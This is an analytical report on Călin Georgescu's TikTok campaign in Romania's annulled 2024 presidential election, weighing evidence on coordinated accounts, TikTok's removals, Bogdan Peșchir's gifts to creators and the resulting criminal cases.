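# Călin Georgescu's TikTok campaign in Romania's 2024 presidential election

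## Who is Călin Georgescu, and what happened in the 2024 election?

Călin Georgescu is a Romanian agronomist and nationalist politician who won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He ran as an independent, declared no campaign spending, and campaigned mainly on TikTok. Polls in early November had put him below 1%. Twelve days after the vote, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, relying on intelligence papers about his online promotion. People still dispute who ran that promotion, who paid for it and how many votes it changed, and the accounts from intelligence services, prosecutors, journalists and TikTok do not always agree.

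Georgescu was born in Bucharest in 1962 and holds a doctorate in soil science. He worked in the environment ministry in the 1990s, ran a national centre for sustainable development from 2000 to 2013, and served from 2010 to 2012 as a UN special rapporteur (an outside expert) on human rights and hazardous waste. The far-right Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR) proposed him as prime minister in 2020 and 2021. He left the party in 2022, after criticism of his pro-Russian statements. By then he had also praised Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator, and Corneliu Zelea Codreanu, founder of the fascist Iron Guard, as national heroes.

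His 2024 programme combined economic and spiritual nationalism. It called for help for farmers, self-sufficiency in food and energy, and a larger role for Christianity in public life. He attacked NATO and the EU but did not propose leaving either, and he promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

### The result and the polls

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | Independent | 2,120,401 | 22.94% |
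| Elena Lasconi | Save Romania Union (USR), centre-right | 1,772,500 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu | Social Democratic Party (PSD) | 1,769,760 | 19.15% |
| George Simion | AUR | 1,281,325 | 13.86% |
| Nicolae Ciucă | National Liberal Party (PNL) | 811,952 | 8.79% |
| Mircea Geoană | Independent | 583,898 | 6.32% |

No candidate won half the vote, so Georgescu and Lasconi were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December. Lasconi finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of Ciolacu, the sitting prime minister, whose Social Democrats missed a presidential runoff for the first time since the fall of communism. Turnout was 52.56%, so roughly one registered voter in eight chose Georgescu.

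The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), the country's domestic agency, later cited polls to show how fast his support had risen. They gave him under 1% between 30 October and 5 November, 6.2% between 15 and 20 November, and 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. Three days later he won 22.94% of the vote. OSW (2024), a research institute in Warsaw, put his average support in independent polls before the vote at 5%. The two sets of figures need not conflict, because an average lags behind when support rises this quickly.

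Even the highest of the SRI's figures is less than half of Georgescu's result. Some of the gap may be voters who decided in the final days, and some may be voters whom pollsters had missed for weeks. Polls that stop on 21 November cannot separate the two, which makes it harder to tie the result to what happened on TikTok in a particular week.

### TikTok from the user's side

TikTok had about nine million users in Romania, a country of about 19 million people. The app opens on the For You feed, where an algorithm chooses videos for each user, mostly from accounts the user does not follow. It bases its choices on which videos the user watches to the end, likes, shares or comments on. A candidate with no party and few followers can therefore reach a large audience if early viewers respond well enough for the algorithm to keep recommending the video. This also gives people a reason to fake those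 responses.

Hashtags are words or phrases marked with a # sign that creators add to a video. They help the system classify the video by topic, and tapping one opens a page of other videos with the same tag. When many creators post under one tag, they can make a theme look like a spontaneous trend even if it isn't.

Creators can also broadcast live while viewers chat and send TikTok gifts. A gift is a virtual item that a viewer buys with real money, and the creator can turn part of its value into cash. People mostly use gifts to tip entertainers, but one user can also use them to pay another inside the app, with no contract or advertisement that an outsider could find.

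### Spending, labels and political advertising

Candidates in Romania must declare their campaign income and spending to the Permanent Electoral Authority (AEP), which checks the accounts. Electoral material, such as posters and videos, must carry an identification code so that voters can tell it is campaign advertising and the authorities can trace it to a campaign. TikTok's own policy is stricter and bans all political advertising, including paying creators for political videos.

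These rules depend on whether someone paid for a video, which viewers can't always tell from watching it. A supporter who films an enthusiastic video for free breaks no TikTok rule and leaves no expense to declare. If somebody pays for the same video, it breaks TikTok's ban, and if it also lacks the code and isn't declared in any campaign's accounts, it raises a problem under Romanian electoral law.

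### From the vote to the annulment

The first challenge to the result came from a minor candidate, who alleged fraud unrelated to TikTok. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the first-round result on 2 December.

The Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs, met on 28 November to consider papers from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. President Klaus Iohannis declassified them on 4 December. The SRI wrote the main note on TikTok, which alleged, among other things, that a network of some 25,000 accounts had promoted Georgescu. These notes summarised what the agencies believed for officials who had to act on it, and no court had tested their claims.

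Two days later the Constitutional Court took up the matter on its own initiative, and all nine judges voted to annul the election. Voting in the runoff was already under way, and the ruling, Curtea Constituțională's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), expressly cancelled the votes already cast.

The judges gave three main reasons. First, they said voters had not formed their opinions freely, because one candidate had benefited from "aggressive promotion" that circumvented electoral law and exploited the platforms' algorithms, his material lacked the legally required markings, and the platforms had given him preferential treatment. Second, in their view, the other candidates had lost online exposure in direct proportion to what he gained. Third, he had reported a budget of zero lei, which contradicted the notes from the SRI and the interior ministry and was hard to reconcile with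 a campaign of that size.

The ruling names neither Georgescu nor Russia. It says that states and other outside bodies must not interfere in elections, but it does not find that any did. Many accounts nevertheless treat Russian interference as established. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, calls the affair proof of Russia's ability and willingness to interfere. Moscow denies interfering. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises one of the court's findings in English as "vote rigging". This translation is misleading because the ruling is about the manipulation of voters and contains no finding of forged ballots or a false count.

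The ruling's factual basis is thin. Apart from the candidate's own declarations to the AEP, the judges relied on the declassified notes and on the remark that everyone knows campaigns cost money. They did not estimate how many votes the promotion had changed. They also gave no figures for their claim that one candidate's exposure had reduced everyone else's in proportion, although this is a claim about how the feeds worked and could in principle be measured.

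The timing also drew criticism. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and asked what had changed since the same court let the first round stand four days earlier. The judges say they took note of the papers once the president had declassified them, but the defence council had discussed those papers before the court confirmed the result. Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff, accused the court of "trampling on democracy", and Simion also objected, according to OSW.

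The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said that it had no competence to examine the Romanian ruling or the facts behind it, according to Secunda TV, a regional broadcaster. It said only that a constitutional court may annul an election in certain circumstances and with safeguards. Both camps later wrongly claimed the commission's support. Elena-Simina Tănăsescu, one of the nine judges and later the court's president, said in an interview reported by Spotmedia that the ruling had passed "the Venice Commission's test". Lasconi said the commission had confirmed that the ruling was abusive.

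The European Court of Human Rights did not examine the evidence either. It rejected Georgescu's complaint in March 2025, largely because the European Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures, not presidencies. The European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had met its duties as a platform, not into the validity of the vote.

### The rerun

After the annulment, all candidates had to register again and collect at least 200,000 signatures. The court had not barred Georgescu from standing, as PISM pointed out, and he tried to run again. On 26 February 2025 police detained him, and prosecutors charged him with several offences, including incitement to actions against the constitutional order. On 9 March, when he was leading the opinion polls, the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy.

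That lead makes the first round harder to explain. By early 2025 the allegations about his TikTok campaign had been front-page news for three months, and a large share of voters wanted him anyway. But this doesn't show that they would have found him in November 2024 without the promotion, because the annulment itself had made him famous.

Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025 and became president.

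### The criminal cases

By December 2026 Georgescu was a defendant in three criminal cases and under house arrest. None of the charges concerns the promotion on TikTok, and prosecutors are pursuing its financing separately. The verdicts in these three cases would not settle who ran the accounts.

The best-known case against Georgescu concerns the days after the annulment. Prosecutors accuse him of complicity in an attempt to commit actions against the constitutional order, and of spreading false information. His co-defendants are Horațiu Potra, who leads a group of mercenaries, and 20 others. On 6 August 2026 the High Court rejected the last preliminary appeals and cleared the case for trial (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The trial opened in September (Ionescu and Vochin, 2026, *Începe procesul în dosarul în care Călin Georgescu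 și Horațiu Potra*).

The judges heard their first witnesses on 2 December. According to a report on the hearing by the national news agency Agerpres, *Martor cu identitate protejată, audiat în dosarul Georgescu* (2026), prosecutors say that Georgescu and people close to him met at a riding centre in Ciolpani on 7 December 2024 and planned for Potra's men to infiltrate the protests against the annulment and create chaos. A witness with a protected identity, who had worked for years as a military instructor in the Democratic Republic of Congo, testified that Potra had posted a WhatsApp message urging the group to take to the streets and use bladed weapons. If true, this testimony is damaging to Potra, but it does not by itself show what Georgescu knew.

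The evidence conflicts on Georgescu's role in the Ciolpani meeting. His bodyguard, Marin Burcea, told the court that he had suggested the meeting himself, because Georgescu was receiving death threats and Burcea wanted Potra's advice on security. But Alexandrina Dumitru, who owns the riding centre with her partner, had told investigators that Georgescu rang her partner himself to ask for tea and privacy, that Georgescu had summoned the others, and that he seemed to lead the conversation. The next hearing is on 17 January 2027.

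In the second case, also at trial, prosecutors accuse him of promoting Romania's fascist leaders of the 1930s, which is a crime there. He denies wrongdoing in both cases and calls the third "politically fabricated", according to The Straits Times' *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (2026).

In that third case, prosecutors indicted Georgescu and a close associate, Ionel Rusen, in November 2026 over an alleged fraud of €1.1 million. Răzvan Leu, a businessman who wanted a €6 million credit line for a precious metals deal, had filed the complaint. Georgescu allegedly sent him to Rusen, who introduced a man representing a Swiss bank. Leu paid a guarantee of €1 million, then another €100,000 on the promise of a larger loan. He never received the loan or got his money back.

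Georgescu went into custody on 29 September. A court ordered his move to house arrest on 13 October (Reuters, *Romanian pro-Russian former presidential candidate to be moved to house arrest*, 2026), but he stayed in custody. On 28 October, the Bucharest Court of Appeal extended his detention by 30 days (Capital, *Călin Georgescu rămâne în arest preventiv încă 30 de zile*, 2026). On 23 November, the same court issued a final order placing him under house arrest with an electronic tag.

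Of the first €1 million in the alleged fraud, €100,000 was supposed to go to Georgescu's presidential campaign, according to Agerpres' *Călin Georgescu, plasat în arest la domiciliu* (2026). The judge who had approved house arrest on 9 November found no proof that any of the money had reached Georgescu.

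## Were the accounts that promoted him coordinated, and by whom?

At least two coordinated groups of accounts promoted Georgescu on TikTok. Volunteers followed instructions from a Telegram channel, and a business that sells fake comments ran tens of thousands of fake accounts. Neither group matches the network of 25,000 accounts that the SRI described to the defence council, and the evidence that Russia directed any of them is weak.

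Platforms and researchers use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that act together while hiding who they are or that they are connected. Supporters who agree in a chat group to post the same hashtag are coordinated, but if they post as themselves, they are doing roughly what campaign volunteers have always done. So it matters whether the accounts belonged to real people, as well as whether somebody organised them.

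### The SRI's 25,000 accounts

In its declassified note on TikTok, *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense*, the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) described 25,000 accounts "directly associated" with Georgescu's campaign. It said these accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. It singled out 797 of them, some dating back to 2016, which had shown almost no activity until 11 November 2024, when the whole network became active. The SRI put their earlier activity at 1% but did not explain what this was a percentage of.

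The SRI also found that the accounts did not share IP addresses. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Somebody who runs thousands of fake accounts from one office will tend to leave them all on a handful of addresses, and investigators look for that pattern. Here each account had its own address, and the SRI concluded that the organisers had spread them out to hide the size of the network. (The unofficial English translation has "facilitate the identification" at this point, but the argument only makes sense if they wanted to hinder it.)

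Most of 25,000 ordinary supporters, each on their own phone, would also have separate IP addresses. If shared addresses are taken as a sign of a bot farm and separate addresses as a sign of a well-hidden one, no result could have cleared the accounts. It would be slightly odd for that many real people to share no addresses at all, since households share a connection and mobile operators often put many customers behind one address. But the SRI did not explain how it checked, so the lack of sharing is weak evidence.

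The dormant accounts are somewhat better evidence. It would be strange for 797 unconnected people to start posting on the same day, but many people use TikTok for years without posting, and an election might prompt them to start. A sudden jump in the accounts' daily activity on 11 November would suggest coordination, while a gradual rise over the next fortnight would suggest growing support. The SRI's note contains no daily activity data and no list of accounts. The 797 accounts are also only about 3% of the alleged network.

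The SRI found dozens more accounts that used its logo or that of its anti-terrorist brigade, with comments implying that state institutions backed Georgescu. It reported finding these around the parliamentary election of 1 December, a week after the first round of the presidential election, so they do little to explain his result in that round.

### The Propagator channel

According to the SRI, the network's organisers worked outside TikTok, on the messaging app Telegram. Their channel, @propagatorcg or "Propagator", opened on 15 June 2024. They told subscribers which hashtags to use, which videos to share and which emoji to put beside the candidate's name. They also explained how to screen-record a video and alter it so that TikTok would treat the copy as original.

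The channel's owners deleted its contents on 6 December, the day of the annulment, but the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that studies online influence campaigns, had already archived much of it. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes more than 1,800 photos and videos for members to repost, along with tutorials on editing apps. On 20 July the organisers published a list of 41 local groups, one for each county. In one message they told members that half an hour a day was enough to make two posts and share them on three or four networks.

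Georgescu's campaign almost certainly knew about this. He used his social media accounts to promote a page of links that included the county groups. On 21 August the channel's organisers posted a 47-second video of him titled "Message for Members", which DFRLab took as a strong sign of direct coordination. In September they sent out new photographs of him that they described as exclusive to the group.

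Much of this is ordinary campaigning, and DFRLab points out that such coordination is not inherently illegal. The advice on disguising copied videos is harder to defend because it was meant to get around TikTok's checks.

The channel was also small on election day, with 1,088 subscribers. It had 3,755 four days later and 5,005 on 1 December, so much of its audience arrived after Georgescu had won. For 1,088 people to run 25,000 accounts, each would have needed about 23. Some may have had several, and the county groups may have reached people who never joined the main channel, but that still leaves a large number of accounts unexplained.

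TikTok's figures make the gap look larger. The company gave them to the Romanian authorities on 28 November, and the SRI included them in the same note. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 157 had joined after the Telegram channel opened, and 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. TikTok tied the rest to real people posting voluntarily. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 76 are part of the 157, but either way real volunteers made up at least four-fifths of the group. TikTok also found 83 accounts that posted set strings of emoji with the candidate's name, and these had left 2,912 comments.

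The SRI did not explain how these numbers fit with its figure of 25,000 accounts. Searching one hashtag won't find every account in a network, and TikTok had a reason to find few, because a large network would have meant its defences had failed. But TikTok had registration data that outside researchers lacked, and it described a small group, mostly enthusiasts.

DFRLab suspected automated engagement with Georgescu's content. In several of his videos, chosen at random, likes rose without a matching rise in views, and shares to WhatsApp arrived in regular pulses. DFRLab saw similar regularity on @numenou11, an account devoted to Georgescu that drew nearly 2.2 million views between 6 August and 8 October. This evidence is suggestive at best. The sample was small, and the data came from a commercial analytics tool, so some of the regularity could reflect when the tool took its readings.

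### What TikTok removed, and when

TikTok's public position changed several times in six weeks, and people on both sides of the argument quote the statement that suits them. TikTok (2024) first rejected reports of fake accounts in a letter of 27 November. It published a statement on its website on 6 December and updated it twice (TikTok, 2024). Its reply of 7 December to the European Commission became widely known only in February 2026, through *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report of the US House Judiciary Committee. The final count appears in TikTok's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2024. TikTok calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour a "covert influence operation".

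| Date | Audience | What TikTok reported |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | Letter to a Romanian office | No covert influence operation in recent weeks and no foreign influence |
| 28 November | Romanian authorities | The #CG11 figures, and a possible network manipulating opinion |
| 6 December | Public | 78 pro-Georgescu accounts with 1,781 followers, run from Romania |
| 7 December | European Commission | No evidence of a 25,000-account network tied to Georgescu's campaign |
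| 17 December | Public | 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, mainly promoting AUR and to a smaller extent Georgescu |
| 7 January 2025 | Public | 22,764 further accounts in the same network, run through a paid vendor |
| Report for July–December 2024 | Signatories of an EU code on disinformation | 27,217 accounts in all, with 70,892 followers |

TikTok said it disrupted the small pro-Georgescu network on 29 November, two days after the first denial. Its executives told members of the European Parliament this on 3 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*.

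That network was tiny, and its accounts mostly repeated the same comments. TikTok also removed similar networks that promoted other candidates, including 12 accounts for Mircea Geoană and 21 for Nicolae Ciucă. A single account could matter far more than these networks did. One that posted only Georgescu material had 1.7 million likes when the polls closed, and TikTok removed it the next day. TikTok counted it among more than 150 accounts impersonating him, and said it had removed over 650 that impersonated other candidates.

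The network of 27,217 accounts is close in size to the SRI's 25,000, but the descriptions don't match, so neither figure confirms the other. TikTok found that the accounts in its network posted comments, not videos, and had about three followers each. They mainly promoted AUR, George Simion's party. A fake engagement vendor, a business that sells likes, follows or comments made by fake accounts, had been paid to post the comments. TikTok did not know who had placed the order or where the customer was.

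On 7 December TikTok denied finding a network "associated with Mr. Georgescu's campaign". Ten days later it announced a far larger network than any it had disclosed before, which had worked partly to promote him. This makes the denial look bad, but it may still be accurate, because TikTok never tied the vendor's accounts to the campaign. According to the SRI's note, TikTok had reported a campaign to promote Georgescu as early as 2020 and had judged it suspicious in 2021. TikTok did not mention this in its letter or website statements.

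### The troll farm

In February 2025 the Romanian news site G4Media reported that prosecutors were investigating a "troll farm", an operation that posts political comments in bulk under false names. According to its article *Russia suspected of involvement in Călin Georgescu’s campaign*, which cited judicial sources, the troll farm had 20,321 TikTok accounts and posted more than 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, starting on 23 November. Ernst (2025) explains in *Romanian prosecutors investigate suspected ‘troll farm’ promoting far-right candidate* that the comments repeatedly tagged Georgescu's account to make it more visible. Software had created an email address for each TikTok account at rambler.ru, a Russian provider. Every address began with "ushakov." or "aleksandrov." and ended in five random characters. Prosecutors asked Turkey for help on 27 January.

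This network is probably the one TikTok banned, or a large part of it. Both consisted of fake accounts that posted comments, and both were traced to Turkey. Both involved a company that sells engagement, which G4Media identified as Social Freak Ltd, a UK-registered company. The reported numbers of accounts differ, and TikTok thought the accounts mainly promoted AUR, whereas G4Media's sources described comments for Georgescu. A vendor can use the same accounts for several customers, which might explain both differences if prosecutors counted only the accounts used to promote Georgescu. G4Media does not connect the two networks, so the link is an inference.

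The troll farm is much less likely to be the network the SRI described. The troll farm's accounts shared devices and IP addresses, and the 15 busiest addresses were all in Turkey, while the SRI stressed that the accounts in its report shared nothing. The accounts the SRI described also became active two weeks before the vote, whereas the troll farm's comments began one day before it. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that prosecutors treat them as two networks and date the troll farm's accounts to 2022 and 2023. If that is right, TikTok's removals do not confirm the SRI's claim.

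The troll farm's comments began on 23 November, so they cannot have caused Georgescu's rise in the opinion polls, which was already under way by the 21st. They could have helped him a little among people who were still deciding on the last day. The reports give no end date for the 2.1 million comments, and TikTok was still banning the vendor's accounts in the second half of December, so many of the comments may have appeared after voting ended.

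Ordering such comments takes little skill or money. The customer supplies a link to a video and the text of the comments, and can pay in cryptocurrency. Šlerka and colleagues at the Czech outlet Investigace.cz bought 1,000 likes for a cat video through a website that Social Freak uses to sell engagement. The likes cost less than three euros and arrived within ten minutes. A foreign state or a single supporter could have ordered the comments promoting Georgescu.

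Šlerka reports that prosecutors accuse Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman who sent large TikTok gifts to creators during the campaign, of helping to finance the troll farm. That accusation is still unproven, and the formal charges Šlerka lists against him are for bribing voters.

### Did Russia direct the accounts?

The SRI's main note mentions Russia only once, where it says TikTok had told the authorities about accounts that targeted users in Romania and Moldova and had links to Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. TikTok later said it had removed 11 such accounts in November, and treated them as remnants of a network it had acted against in September. The SRI did not claim that these accounts promoted Georgescu or attribute the 25,000 accounts to Moscow. The declassified notes also alleged cyberattacks on election systems, probably with a foreign government behind them. DFRLab observed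 that the agencies gave no concrete evidence for this, and even a proven attack on a server would not show who ran the TikTok accounts.

DFRLab had found no ties to Russian-affiliated groups when it published its study in mid-December 2024. It did notice that Georgescu's groups were named after local districts, as were the Telegram chatbots run by Ilan Shor's pro-Kremlin network in Moldova. Moldovan authorities had blocked more than 95 of those chatbots during that autumn's presidential campaign. The resemblance is weak evidence of a Russian link, because organising supporters by county is an obvious choice for any national campaign.

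The main clue pointing to Russia in the troll-farm inquiry is the email provider. But a vendor that needs 20,000 addresses may use whichever service lets its software open them, and the other leads point to Turkey, Britain and a Romanian suspect. The details in G4Media's article therefore don't fully support its headline. Šlerka wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been able to prove Russian influence, and the criminal cases against Georgescu don't provide that proof.

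The US House Judiciary Committee has made the most forceful case against the Russian explanation. Its Republican-led staff obtained TikTok's correspondence by subpoena and published their report on 3 February 2026, as part of a wider argument that the EU censors political speech. TikTok's investigators had repeatedly told Romanian and EU officials that they had no evidence of a Russian operation for Georgescu. In a reply dated 13 December 2024, TikTok listed three covert networks from the election period. None came from Russia, and only one, with fewer than 2,000 followers, had promoted him.

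These documents are valuable because they show what TikTok told regulators in private. The staff are right that TikTok found no Russian operation behind Georgescu, but their chapter on Romania stops at that second reply and omits the vendor's network, whose first 4,453 accounts TikTok announced four days later. Anyone relying on the chapter would think that the only fake network behind Georgescu had 78 accounts. The staff also call the 25,000-account network the "key allegation" of Russian interference, although the SRI did not link it to Russia.

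Nuttall's *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman called the committee's censorship allegations "pure nonsense". According to Stiripesurse's *Nicusor Dan*, President Nicușor Dan said that the committee's report only partly reflected the response of one private company, and he pointed out that TikTok had itself admitted finding hidden networks. Spotmedia's *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report* also contrasts the committee's claim with TikTok's later account of its removals. Simion, by contrast, cited the report in a call for early elections, according to Ernst's *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (2026). The report omits the network that, in TikTok's assessment, mainly promoted Simion's party, though a party can benefit from fake accounts without having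 ordered them.

Dan also argued that NATO, EU and British reports had documented Russian involvement in European elections, including Romania's. Those reports may justify suspicion, but identifying the customer who paid for these comments would require evidence about the purchase itself, such as the vendor's payment records.

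## Who paid for the promotion?

Investigators and journalists have documented two main sources of money. Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader, sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to TikTok users during the campaign, many of whom were promoting Georgescu. The National Liberal Party (PNL), which was backing Nicolae Ciucă, paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody has publicly shown that Russia or Georgescu supplied any of this money.

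### The zero-lei declaration

Georgescu told the electoral authority, the AEP, that his campaign had spent nothing. This is hard to believe literally, since a presidential candidate needs 200,000 signatures and even printing the forms costs money. But volunteers did much of the work without pay, as the Propagator channel shows. His team could have left out some small expenses without being involved in the far larger spending by other people.

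It matters more whether Georgescu's team arranged or accepted that spending. If strangers paid creators on their own initiative, he may have believed what he told the AEP. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that prosecutors contrasted Georgescu's zero declaration with Peșchir's spending when they asked a court to arrest Peșchir. Dediu (2026), in *Bogdan Peșchir a fost trimis în judecată pentru coruperea alegătorilor*, goes further, saying that Georgescu declared nothing because people like Peșchir had illegally paid for him. But prosecutors have charged Peșchir with bribing voters, not with financing a campaign.

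The €100,000 that was supposed to go to Georgescu's campaign in the alleged fraud is a weak lead on who paid for the promotion, because a judge found no proof that it reached him. According to Teraz.sk's *V Rumunsku obžalovali exkandidáta na prezidenta Georgescua z podvodu* (2026), investigators also say the group behind the alleged fraud operated until October 2023, a year before his rise on TikTok.

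### Bogdan Peșchir's gifts

Peșchir lives in Brașov, Transylvania. On TikTok, as "bogpr", he had almost 200,000 followers and a reputation as the country's most generous tipper. Weinglass (2026) explains what his gifts cost in *A Romanian Presidential Election Intervened by Crypto Traders*, a profile for Bloomberg Businessweek. A virtual rose costs one coin, slightly more than a cent. A "lion" costs 30,000 coins (more than $300), and a "universe" costs 44,999 (more than $450). The creator can cash in about half of what the sender paid, and TikTok keeps the rest.

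Large gifts also drew attention to Peșchir. His username appeared on screen beside the animation, and creators often stopped to thank him by name. Viewers could see whom he rewarded and for what. A creator who wanted a lion could therefore start praising Georgescu without any agreement with Peșchir, which makes it hard to prove what a particular gift was for.

For months his gifts had little to do with politics. In March 2024 he sent the singer Nicolae Guță gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars. He also tipped parents of terminally ill children, and people who filmed themselves driving or chopping wood. Prosecutors argue that he was making creators dependent on him so that he could exploit them during the campaign. This is possible, but it would mean he started spending heavily about eight months before the vote to help a candidate with almost no support in the polls. A simpler explanation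 is that he was a rich man who gave the early gifts as a hobby, and that the hobby became political in the autumn.

### How much he gave

Published figures for Peșchir's spending range from $290,000 to more than €1 million, because they cover different periods and different gifts.

| Who gave the figure | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | Over €1 million | Up to November 2024 | His TikTok donations in total |
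| Prosecutors, spring 2025 | About $879,000 | Ten months before the election | Gifts to more than 250 Romanian influencers |
| TikTok, cited by the SRI | $381,000 | 24 October to 24 November 2024 | Gifts in the last month before the vote |
| Prosecutors, October 2026 | $290,225 | 13 October to 27 November 2024 | 868 gifts ($251,065) and six cryptocurrency transfers ($39,160) |

VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported the SRI's total in December 2024. That total is compatible with the $879,000 because the SRI did not limit its count to ten months of gifts to Romanian influencers. The indictment is harder to reconcile with TikTok's figure. Prosecutors counted $251,065 in gifts over 46 days, while TikTok counted $381,000 over a shorter period within those 46 days, so prosecutors must have left out at least $130,000 in gifts.

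Prosecutors probably charged only the gifts they thought they could tie to votes for Georgescu. VSquare says the $381,000 went to "various TikTok users", and Peșchir's lawyer, Cristian Sirbu, says his client also tipped supporters of other candidates. But Weinglass describes the whole sum as gifts to accounts supporting Georgescu. If that is right, prosecutors left out about a third of it for some other reason.

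The number of alleged offences has grown from the 265 that VSquare reported in May 2025 to 874, even though the sum has shrunk. Prosecutors probably counted recipients at first and now count each gift and transfer separately.

EDMO (2025), from the European Digital Media Observatory, describes the $381,000 as payments made through FameUp, an online marketplace where advertisers hire small influencers. This appears to be a mistake, since the SRI's figure was for Peșchir's gifts, which had no visible connection to the FameUp payments.

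### The charge of bribing voters

Prosecutors indicted Peșchir on 9 October 2026. They allege that he sent the 868 gifts to 105 TikTok users and made the six cryptocurrency transfers to two people. The gifts averaged about $2,400 per user, and the cryptocurrency transfers averaged almost $20,000 per person. TikTok takes no commission on cryptocurrency transfers.

Pușcaș (2026), in *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*, reports that prosecutors accuse Peșchir of recruiting influencers with large audiences, paying them regularly to promote Georgescu and disguising the payments as rewards for creative work during long live broadcasts. He allegedly steered the discussion in those broadcasts towards voting for Georgescu and gave gifts directly to viewers who had declared their support. Prosecutors say users came to believe that a vote for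 Georgescu would earn them a gift.

The payments to influencers look like undeclared political advertising, but gifts to viewers who promise their vote are much closer to what most people would call bribery. A court might accept that Peșchir paid for propaganda and still doubt that he bought votes, so it matters how much of the $290,225 went to ordinary viewers.

Some of the alleged bribes may also have come too late to affect the first round. The indictment covers a period ending three days after the vote, and the last cryptocurrency transfer took place on 25 November, the day after the vote. Peșchir may have been paying what he had promised earlier, or paying with the runoff in mind.

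### The messages in the case file

Romanian news outlets published messages from the case file within days of the indictment. According to Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), Peșchir contacted someone involved in Georgescu's campaign 11 days before the vote. "I have a few ideas and a lot of money," he wrote. Pricop's *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (2026) identifies the contact as a volunteer who had helped collect signatures. Over the next few days Peșchir discussed influencers, tests on several accounts and ways to push broadcasts promoting Georgescu up TikTok's rankings. Georgescu and his campaign coordinator both heard about Peșchir's involvement.

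These messages are the best evidence against the zero-lei declaration because they suggest that the campaign knew a rich supporter was spending money on its behalf, though they don't show that the campaign had asked him to. The indictment dates his first gift to 13 October, a month before this approach, so he seems to have started on his own.

Someone using Georgescu's official TikTok account also exchanged messages with Peșchir on 23 November, the day before the vote. According to Mediafax's *STENOGRAME Pariuri pe victoria lui Georgescu, discutate de pe contul oficial* (2026), they discussed rising views, supposed attacks on Georgescu's live broadcasts and bets on his victory. One message from the account read, "I put 167 lei on him when he was at 555," referring to the bookmakers' odds. The sender calls Georgescu "him", so this was probably a member of his team and not the candidate. Filipescu's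 *Dosarul lui Bogdan Peșchir* (2026) adds that the exchange included an invitation to continue on secure apps.

The conversation ended when the person writing from the official account said they were deleting it and recommended that Peșchir do the same. That recommendation suggests the writer expected the contact to embarrass the campaign, although a bet of about €34 is harmless enough and people delete messages for many reasons. It also makes it harder to believe that nobody around Georgescu knew who Peșchir was.

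Prosecutors believe Peșchir's donations drew in a group of creators known as Makaveli, Pian, Alin, Feraru and Bamba, who began promoting Georgescu intensively about two weeks before the vote, according to Mediafax's *„L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?”* (2026). When someone asked Peșchir in a private message whether he had paid Makaveli, he boasted of delivering "checkmate" on TikTok, which neither denied the payment nor quite admitted it. *„Toți se vând pentru bani!”* (Buciu, 2026) quotes another message asking how many of the people who had received the money would actually vote. The sender evidently thought the gifts were supposed to produce votes.

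Some exchanges help the defence. Six days before the election, a creator named Costel Niculae offered to rally people in his community and asked why Peșchir was leaving him out. Peșchir answered that he did not plan to pay anyone and that Niculae should do what he thought was right. He still sent Niculae gifts totalling $4,207. Another man, just out of prison, offered to hand out Georgescu leaflets for money. Peșchir said he would support the man if he did it in a live broadcast, and sent him one gift worth $48.88.

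Prosecutors think Peșchir avoided explicit deals because he knew they were illegal. Police found searches for "election bribery" and for Romania's campaign finance law on his computer. He says he looked up the law to make sure he didn't break it. His replies to Niculae are weak evidence either way, since a cautious supporter could have written them as easily as someone hiding bribes. His offer of "a lot of money" to the campaign is harder to explain innocently. Sirbu says his client had told people he was not giving money for political purposes, but that offer was plainly political.

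### His denial and the source of his wealth

Peșchir denied all wrongdoing in emails to Weinglass, who published the profile in February 2026, before the indictment. He said the government had no evidence and had invented the story to justify annulling the election. He also denied taking orders from Moscow, and said he had earned the money himself and simply liked Georgescu.

Investigators searched Peșchir's homes in Brașov in December 2024 and seized $7 million, according to Radio Moldova's *Romanian tycoon arrested*. The authorities say his known businesses don't explain this wealth. Peșchir worked for nearly a decade at BitXatm, a company that ran Bitcoin cash machines, and says he has traded cryptocurrency full time since 2023. RFE/RL found that his LinkedIn page listed him as an employee of Globaya, a British company opened by a man connected with BitXatm. Somebody who held cryptocurrency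 through those years could have become rich legally, and Peșchir says anyone who understands blockchains can check his investments. His unexplained wealth is a good reason to investigate him, but it isn't evidence that a foreign state paid him.

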